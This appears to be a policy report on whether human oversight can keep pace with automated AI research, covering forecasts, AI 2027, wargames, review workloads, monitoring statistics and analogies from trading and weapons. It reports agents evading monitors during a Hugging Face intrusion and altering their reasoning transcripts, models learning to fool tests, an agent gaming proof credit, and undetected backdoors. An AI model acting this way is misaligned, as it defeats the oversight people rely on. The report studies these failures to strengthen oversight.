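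Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate AI research well before it could do that. Recent benchmark results also suggest that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

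These dates don't show how fast progress would be after automation. Somebody could expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and still think that each new generation of AI would take months, because of long training runs or weak returns to research. Forethought puts the chance that software progress would keep accelerating after its initial jump at about 60%. The AI Futures Project models the later stages, and the August version of its model gave very fast progress a lower probability because it included the time needed to train each new AI model. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, also assumed a one-in-four chance that unknown delays would make the step from automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks take at least six months.

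The group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they can't be evidence that people would fail to slow it down.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe an intelligence explosion at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. They drew on trends, expert feedback and wargames. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

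The scenario gives AI's effect on research as a multiplier on the pace that people would achieve alone. One milestone is the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that a company could use to run 30 agents for every human researcher it has, on 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than a person. The definition leaves out choosing which experiments to run, so somebody would still need to direct the agents.

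People lose that role during 2027. At the start of the year, AI carries out research tasks under human direction. Later it runs open-ended research by itself, and eventually it improves itself faster than people can follow. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and a committee's decision determines which one happens. People therefore still make the crucial decision, but they must judge research they no longer fully understand.

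Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The split between the endings shows what they think a committee's choice could change, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how a real committee would vote or whether a company would convene one.

The scenario is specific enough for readers to check it against events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It thought the account of coding automation in early 2026 had been very accurate. The predictions about politics and society were less accurate. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and a survey showed that public attention to AI had grown less than the group expected.

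Even the comparison of research speed with the scenario is unstable. In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues placed that contribution five months ahead of the scenario.

### Tabletop exercises

Players make the decisions in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that a group of academics has run since 2019. They take the parts of AI developers and of governments, such as those of the United States and China, and use cards and dice to play out a race to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project bears out a widespread fear that runaway competition will drive reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Facilitators who reviewed 43 games similarly found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial.

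Those games took almost 200 hours in total, or under five hours each, to cover events that would last years, so players were always short of time, however fast AI advanced in the story. Their reckless choices might have come from fear of a rival, from the limited playing time, or from knowing that nobody would really get hurt. Organisers could separate these causes by running the same scenario with longer turns, or with no rival close behind.

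The person running a game also shapes the result. One participant in the AI Futures Project's wargame wanted a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies instead of relying on the game master's improvised rulings. If a game master decides on the spot that a company loses its lead by pausing, any lesson players draw about the disadvantages of pausing comes from that ruling. *AI 2027* drew on wargames, so agreement between the scenario and such games is not independent confirmation.

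### What an invented future can show

In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says that a vague prediction is more likely to come true, but working through the details produces specific hypotheses that people can examine. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full. When Lifland and his coauthors published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

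Scenarios and exercises are better at finding problems than at estimating odds. They can reveal that a committee would need evidence nobody had planned to collect, or that two officials each expected the other to order a halt. A company could use them to rehearse an approval decision and time how long the approvers take. But an exercise can't show whether those people would stop a profitable project with a competitor weeks behind, because it can't reproduce the real stakes.

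## Which decisions would come too fast for human deliberation

If research sped up, people would lose control of some decisions before others. A board could still keep up with decisions about new data centres long after its company's staff had stopped reading every change to the code. The order would depend on how many decisions of each kind there are, how long people have to make each one and how hard each is to understand.

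### Three tests

A decision fails the volume test when more decisions of its kind arise than the available reviewers can examine. It fails the time test when events settle it before the responsible person or body can finish deliberating. It fails the understanding test when reviewers have the time such a decision normally takes but can't understand this particular case within it. People can't properly deliberate on a decision that fails any of these tests, even if someone still signs it.

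A decision can fail one of the tests and pass the others. Decisions to merge code can fail on volume alone. A programmer may need only ten minutes to check a change, and none of the changes may be urgent, but a team of 20 can't read 30,000 of them a day. Decisions about an incident can fail on time alone. If agents start uploading confidential files to the public internet at three in the morning, everybody on call would agree to stop them, but the upload may finish before anyone wakes up. A company's leaders might have just one new model to consider and three weeks to do it, yet still be unable to follow the research behind it.

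The remedies differ as well. Hiring more reviewers reduces a backlog, but it doesn't help with an incident that is over in minutes. That calls for an automatic cut-off or an order written in advance. None of these measures helps leaders who can't follow the evidence. AI-written summaries could save them time, but they would then be judging the summary and would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

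It is also hardest to notice when reviewers don't understand what they are approving. If they have too many decisions to review, a visible backlog builds up, and if they have too little time, they miss deadlines. But the designated reviewers may still approve a decision they don't understand on schedule.

### Eight decisions at different speeds

The table compares how often eight kinds of decision arise with how long the people responsible might need for each. The speed-ups are multiples of the pace in autumn 2026. An asterisk marks an illustrative assumption. The intervals at higher speeds assume that decisions become more frequent in proportion to the pace of progress.

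| Decision | Interval now | At 2 times the pace | At 10 times | At 26 times | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching experiments and merging code | 3 seconds* | 1.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Individual researchers, AI agents and automated monitors | 10 minutes* |
| Changing training environments and rewards | 7 days* | 3.5 days | 17 hours | 6 hours | Research team leaders | 2 days* |
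| Starting or continuing a training run | 90 days* | 45 days | 9 days | 3.5 days | Senior research managers | 14 days* |
| Internal deployment of a new model | 38 days | 19 days | 4 days | 35 hours | Company leaders, with safety advisers | 21 days* |
| Public release | 21 days | 10.5 days | 2 days | 19 hours | Company leaders, with safety advisers | 21 days* |
| Response to an incident | 30 days | 15 days | 3 days | 28 hours | Staff on call, then company leaders | 1 hour* to contain, 30 days* to investigate |
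| A government rule | 2 years* | 1 year | 73 days | 4 weeks | Legislature or regulator | 18 months* |
| A data centre or chip plant | 1 year* | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Board, investors and public authorities | 6 months* |

The unmarked intervals are rough estimates from single companies. The 38 days for internal deployment come from the dates The Indian Express gives for three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and September or October. The 21 days for public release are Anthropic's average from June to November. The interval for incidents comes from a September Scripps News report that OpenAI had disclosed six previously unreported cases from the previous six months of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. That count leaves out incidents already known, so the true interval is shorter. The 90 days for training are based on the assumption that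 a company makes one long run at a time.

A body that handles one case at a time can keep up only if the speed-up is no greater than the current interval between cases divided by the time it needs for each. This limit is about 6.4 times the pace of autumn 2026 for training runs (90 divided by 14), but only about 1.8 times for internal deployment.

Routine research choices would be the first to come too fast for people to approve individually. No one could approve a launch or a merge every three seconds, and few companies would want that. Their researchers have already delegated much of this work. On the automation scale that Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, Claude "leads" a piece of work when it takes the task from a broad instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves. The next and highest level differs mainly in removing human approval. AI would find the problem,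 develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved. Anthropic says it has not reached that level in any area it measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Changes to training environments and rewards look equally routine but have more lasting effects. An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with, and the reward is the score it learns to increase. If a model can earn a high score by fooling the tests in a programming environment, training will teach it to fool tests. If a company made one such change a week and each took two days to check, reviewers would fall behind once the pace exceeded 3.5 times today's. A large company probably makes these changes far more often than weekly, so its reviewers may fall behind at a smaller speedup.

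### Training runs and internal deployment

People would be most likely to fight over decisions about training and internal deployment. These decisions are few enough for leaders to make in person and important enough to justify the effort, but as research sped up, each week of waiting would hold back more progress. At ten times the pace of autumn 2026, a three-week review that held up all research would delay as much work as 30 weeks of research at the autumn 2026 pace.

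A company can delay the start of a training run until reviewers are ready, but once the run is under way, the model keeps getting more capable while they deliberate, unless someone pauses it. If training runs stay long while progress speeds up, each run would cover several generations of improvement. Reviewers would then have enough time to decide whether to start a run, but they might not understand what they were approving.

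A company could set up several panels to review internal deployments. Three panels could keep up with 5.4 times the present pace of development, compared with 1.8 times for one panel. But at ten times the present pace, five newer models would be finished before a panel completed its three-week review. If the company kept using each new model for research during the review, the panel would be ruling on a model that had already helped build its successors.

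The table's intervals therefore apply to a company that doesn't wait for the panel to agree. The company largely sets the deadline for these decisions itself, so it could give the panel enough time by holding each model until the panel agrees, though development would be slower.

### Releases, incidents, rules and buildings

Humans could more easily keep approving public releases. Under the table's assumptions, a single panel is already working at its limit, but a company can build many models and release only a few, so faster research needn't mean more frequent releases. People might still carefully approve each product long after they had stopped approving the models that built it.

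Incidents don't allow that choice, because the agents' speed sets the deadline. A person can order a halt only once somebody has noticed the problem. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that monitoring failed to flag what OpenAI's agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's leaders could still make the larger decision to pause training afterward, but nobody was alerted in time to decide whether to stop the agents during the attack.

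For government rules, the interval in the table is the time before a rule needs revising because AI has changed. If that takes two years now and a revision takes 18 months, regulators fall behind once AI development reaches 1.3 times its present pace. Chan and colleagues conclude in their paper on intelligence explosions that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. A rule with a built-in trigger, such as a duty that begins at a set level of automation, would let legislators deliberate while they still have months to do so, but they would have to choose the trigger before seeing the situation it was meant for.

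Faster software research does little to speed up construction, so boards and planning authorities would still have their usual time to decide whether to approve a data centre or chip plant. But they would struggle to know what they were approving. If a plant takes two years to build and software advances at ten times today's pace, software will advance as much between approval and opening as it would in 20 years at today's pace.

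### How many reviewers the agents would need

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each agent needed one human approval a day and each approval took ten minutes, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Ten times as many agents would need 6,250 reviewers.

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so 625 reviewers would be expensive but possible, and 6,250 might be more than a company's whole research staff. Chan and colleagues consider a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers possible after full automation. That workforce would need more than 400,000 reviewers, which is more than any company could plausibly hire.

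One approval a day is also a light requirement. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each made over 1,000 a day. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would have taken about 11,000 people working eight hours every day of the month.

At Anthropic, software rather than a person checks every action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August, this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the highest-priority cases, which at an hour each would occupy little more than one full-time employee.

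This arrangement passes the volume test easily, and would still pass with ten times as many agents, because people decide only on the cases that software flags. Their oversight is therefore only as good as the software's selection. The published figures count what the monitors caught but don't estimate how many harmful actions got through.

Alan Chan, lead author of the paper on intelligence explosions, told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. Reviewing a long record after an attack is a different task from blocking single actions as they happen, so these accounts aren't direct evidence about Anthropic's monitors. They are still a reason to find out how often the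 monitors miss actions they should block before relying on them.

Faster reviews would have the same effect as more staff. If AI assistance cut each approval from ten minutes to one, the original 625 reviewers could handle 300,000 agents. This calculation doesn't cover whether a person can still catch a serious mistake in one minute, which is a question for the understanding test.

### Eleven weeks and two models

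METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic provides a real case to set beside these invented ones. The assessors began with one frontier model just completed and ended with about two more. (The first of the two may have been ready shortly before they arrived.)

METR managed to include the newer models, so its conclusions weren't out of date when published. It also wasn't deciding whether any model was safe to use, and nothing at Anthropic had to wait for the results. The comparison shows how long a careful outside investigation takes, which matters if governments or companies want to make approval depend on such investigations.

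With a new model every 38 days and 11 weeks for each review, about two reviews would always be under way. At ten times the pace, there would be about 20. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, so 20 such teams would need only around 50 people, which a large company or a government could easily afford. But each team would deliver its verdict about 20 models late, and spending more money would barely shorten that delay.

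Some of the 11 weeks might be avoidable. Outside evaluators who already worked inside a company would know its systems and wouldn't need to start by asking for access. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A larger team could also split up the interviews and data, but interpreting them would probably be harder to divide, since METR's view of what was limiting Anthropic's progress changed several times as new details came in.

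An earlier review, which METR published in May, depended on the passage of time in another way. It assessed part of a risk report from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

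More than two months of experience made up for a weak argument. If development were ten times faster, more than three generations would pass in that time. Reviewers would have to decide on the argument alone or fall further behind while they waited for experience.

Outsiders can also learn too late that a company's account was misleading. In November, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who had based a policy on the August report would have relied on it for more than two months.

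### Measuring whether oversight keeps up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to track such problems inside a company. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, and oversight capacity is how much the company could provide with its staff, expertise and tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the demand and the oversight the company actually achieves.

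The staffing example illustrates the difference between capacity and achievement. Suppose 30,000 agents generate work that needs 5,000 hours of review a day, and the company has 400 qualified reviewers with a capacity of 3,200 hours. If managers assign 100 of them to improving the next model, the rest achieve 2,400 hours, which leaves a gap of 2,600. Hiring would close only part of that gap if managers kept moving people to other work. Hours are also a crude measure, because a reviewer can spend them without understanding the work under review.

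Automation could widen or narrow the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI agents leave detailed logs and can work under constant monitoring that people would find intolerable. They might come to make fewer mistakes than people, and they free researchers from routine work. But researchers may spend that time making models more capable, which creates more to oversee. Those who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors in it. And if each generation of models brings a larger jump in capability, each decision about a new generation matters more.

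The paper lists 14 measures of automation and its effects. Several bear directly on whether people can still decide.

| Measure | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Share of working time spent directing and checking AI systems | Time spent doesn't show the quality of attention |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in a random sample of AI-produced work, what review each item had, and when someone found the defect | Existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors |
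| Red-team experiments | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the oversight system catches | A test setting may differ from real work |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems tried to undermine real research | Systems that evade detection don't appear in the count |
| AI permission lists | Actions that AI systems may take, and the approval each one needs | Approval may be perfunctory in practice |
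| Surveys on major decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo | Staff may play down the part AI had |

The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap. If the share of defects that survive human review rises from one quarter to the next, reviewers are falling behind, regardless of the official procedure. Retrospectives are also among the most laborious measures, because the company has to track which work came from AI and agree on what counts as a defect. Red-team experiments would show what proportion of harmful actions get past the monitors, a figure missing from Anthropic's monitoring statistics.

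None of the 14 directly measures whether decisions pass the time test. A company could add a measure that does by recording, for each major approval, when the request arrived, when reviewers decided, and when events would have settled the matter without them. If reviewers spent steadily less time on each case while the cases got longer, that would be an early sign of trouble.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag behind events. They also point out that one task only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, might hold back the whole process. Automating that task could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the measures. A company that waited for the measures to look alarming might therefore have little time to act.

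### Whether people could keep only the large decisions

There is a good case that losing most of these decisions wouldn't matter, because many are trivial and a company can undo a faulty code change or repeat a failed experiment. Programmers stopped writing processor instructions by hand decades ago. They now write in higher-level languages and let a compiler do the translation, and the software still does roughly what they intended. People could similarly let AI handle the routine choices and keep the few that set the direction of research.

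People still make those few decisions. No publicly disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the policy institute RAND by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues.

It looks feasible for a company's leaders to keep making the direction-setting decisions over a wide range of speeds. Suppose each model generation requires 12 of these decisions, and each takes the leaders a full day. At a tenfold pace, a generation lasts 18 days, so the decisions would take two thirds of their time. At about 15 times the pace, the decisions would take all of it. At 26 times, a generation would last only seven days, which is too short for 12 days of decisions. With these invented numbers, leaders could keep up in the growth models' tenfold case but not with weekly generations.

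The harder objection is that small choices accumulate. A board would certainly want to discuss a change that cut a 90-day training run to a week, but it might never hear about 250 improvements of 1% each, which together have the same effect. Changes to rewards can add up in the same way. Each could make a model slightly more inclined to please its graders, and reviewers might not find any single change worth stopping.

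The effects of a change also become harder to undo as later work builds on it. An engineer can restore an old reward function in a minute, but models trained on the altered one have already learned from it and may have produced training data for their successors. Undoing the effects could mean retraining several models.

Small choices also shape the large ones. If AI agents choose which 10,000 experiments to run, discard most of the results and present three promising directions, the board will pick one of the three. The board still formally makes the decision, but it can't know what a different selection would have shown. The proposed survey on major decisions therefore covers who generated the options as well as who chose among them.

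Random checks would partly address this objection. If one change in 1,000 has a serious defect, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the agents made 100,000 changes that month or 100 million. At ten minutes per change, 13 reviewers could check the sample in about a week. The method works at almost any volume, as long as reviewers recognise the defects they see. It can reveal a widespread drift in how the agents work, and reviewers could look at the sampled changes together to see where they lead.

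Reviewing a random sample of changes does little to catch a rare, deliberate act such as planting a backdoor. If one of a million changes contained a hidden backdoor, a sample of 3,000 would miss it 99.7% of the time.

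## What happened to human approval in code review, markets and weapons

AI agents already write code faster than programmers can read it, so software companies have a version of the volume problem. Share traders and missile crews ran short of time to make decisions decades ago. In some of these fields, people stopped approving individual decisions. In others, they kept the power to approve but stopped using it carefully. In nuclear command, governments insisted that humans keep making the decisions.

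### Three times the code, with little more attention

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

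AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46-fold. Reviewers had to handle all the extra work, whatever its cause. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment held at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

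Together, these figures imply that the company's staff wrote perhaps two thirds more substantive reviews than before. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled.

The usual signs of declining code quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging their AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and anyone who thinks human review is indispensable has to explain it. AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or people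 may never have caught many.

The merge rate would stay high if the code were good, but also if reviewers approved everything unread. Reverts count only the mistakes someone has noticed, and a team that reads less may notice less. Neither figure covers security holes, outages, or code that nobody will understand when it needs changing in two years. He and his colleagues also warn that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. The flat rates are therefore weak evidence of how well anyone reviewed the code, but they do show that an organisation can lose much of its human review without the loss showing up in its main measure of success.

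Reviewers of public code also comment less than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, as they had in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no trace of AI.

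Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If comments per line fell to about 40% of their earlier level while lines nearly tripled, reviewers were writing roughly as many comments as before. The reviewer at He's company who kept commenting on three pull requests a month is consistent with this. A person's attention seems to be nearly fixed, so each line gets less of it as output grows.

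Studies of individual pull requests agree less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes by a person working with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human changes, even though all five agents' changes merged faster. At He's company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. There is probably no single rate of human review for AI-written code, because agents do different kinds of work in different projects and some maintainers have no colleague to ask for a review.

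Some researchers at AI companies have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and got worse at debugging. This supports the worry that researchers who no longer write code lose the knowledge needed to check it.

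### What people approve when an agent keeps asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each file change and each command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic has published how users responded to these requests.

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful user might approve just as many. But 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

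The same people rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for a whole piece of work. Users see plans less often than commands, need some thought to read them, and probably have a view on them. They may also reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But the rates do suggest that people still exercise judgement when they are asked a few substantial questions.

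Experienced Claude users approve fewer steps individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data from early 2026 showing that new users let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in. That works when a person can notice a mistake and stop Claude before it does damage.

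Anthropic then ran a kind of test that was not possible with He's company data. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

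Anthropic had built an automatic classifier to replace the prompts, and it blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, the testers stopped six, or about one in twenty. Adding a person as a second check would therefore have contributed almost nothing, at least with people working in this way.

One reason for caution about these numbers is that Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Another is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic's figures from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the automatic ones. These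 figures are harder to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions, users who choose different modes may do different work, and an AI model did the grading.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It removed the human approval step because, by its own measurements, that step had stopped protecting anyone. The decision now returns to a person after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

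Older research suggests that this kind of inattention isn't specific to coding. In a 1999 experiment reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had only the instruments, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right about when to act. When the aid failed to point out an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. The students with the aid did worse because it was good enough to rely on, an effect psychologists call automation bias.

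Bodkin and colleagues cite another experiment, by Mosier and others in 1996, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. Accountability may not help a reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day, because even a conscientious person has limited time to check them.

Anthropic's testers had enough time to decide, because the dangerous command was held until they answered. A simulation at Google DeepMind reportedly went wrong too fast for anyone to step in. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a mock mathematics conference of 100 AI agents, in which one agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing and others copied it. The contest collapsed within about half an hour, and people read other agents' complaints only after it was over.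 The organisers could safely let the simulation run, so it is weak evidence of how fast a person on duty would have reacted.

### Share trading: limits in advance and automatic halts

Traders once agreed each deal in person or by telephone. Today computer programs send most orders, too fast for people to approve each one. Automated trading contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour.

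The staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed that afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though the price was falling.

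The contracts lost about 5% in less than five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. The pause was too short for even one person to read a screen and think. It helped because it broke a loop between programs, without any human judgement.

Individual shares had no such safeguard. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards.

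The regulators introduced trading halts rather than trying to restore human approval of orders. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute halts for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. It later replaced these with price bands that move with the market. Trading in a share now pauses if its price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds. Exchanges also stop the entire market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. These longer halts give people time to decide whether to cancel orders, change a program or stay out of the market.

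In November 2010 the SEC also adopted its market access rule, which required brokers to install automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset financial limit before it reaches an exchange. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest share traders in the United States, nearly put itself out of business on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a technician installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last. When the market opened, old code on that server kept sending orders because it didn't register that customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

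Human supervision failed at Knight in several ways that an AI company might recognise. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people generally didn't read them. The firm's main tool for monitoring its positions relied entirely on people to notice a problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. When engineers responded, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

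The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. In 2014 the SEC adopted a regulation requiring exchanges and other core market systems to test their software and plan for failures, but it did not cover ordinary brokers. Knight's case shows that a preset limit protects a firm only if it triggers automatically, because a person who has to enforce the limit, like one who has to approve a decision, may act too late.

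### Air defence: a minute to overrule the machine

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. It can either fire automatically unless an operator intervenes, or wait for an operator's approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three people.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile diving at the battery's own radar. The aircraft gave no identifying signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. Their communications equipment was still in transit,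 so they also couldn't get a wider picture from other units. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

A person who believes a missile will arrive in a minute can't reasonably wait to see what happens. The Patriot crew had time to press a button but couldn't independently check the computer's output, so their decision added little to the computer's. Their approval would have failed the understanding test even if they'd had a few more minutes.

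A January 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind. But in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, the system was likely to misclassify one eventually, even if such mistakes were very rare.

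The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by better displays and training. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Code, but both decisions can be right, because a person is worth keeping in the process when that person has information the machine lacks. Anthropic had compared its users with the classifier and found that the users did much worse. In Iraq, the computer's classification was wrong, and a crew with better information could have corrected it.

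But the army kept the automatic mode. If dozens of missiles arrive at once, no crew can approve each shot, and waiting could kill the crew and the people they are protecting.

### Nuclear command: a human decision within minutes

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Once officers have detected and assessed an attack, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to respond. Governments still haven't automated this decision, so speed alone doesn't determine whether a human or a machine decides.

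In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The Soviet Union came closest to automating this decision with Perimeter, a system designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. But former Soviet officers have said that a small crew in a bunker still had to take the final step.

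False alarms show the value of a human check. On 9 November 1979, American command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars and found no missiles. Test data had entered the live warning system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. In June 1980, a failed computer chip produced more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack.

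Unlike the Patriot crew, these officers had separate instruments they could check the alarm against. They also resolved the question before it reached the president. No American president has ever had to decide whether to launch under such a warning, so nobody knows how well one would deliberate in ten minutes. The president would also choose among war plans that staff had prepared long before, so even here much of the deliberation happens in advance.

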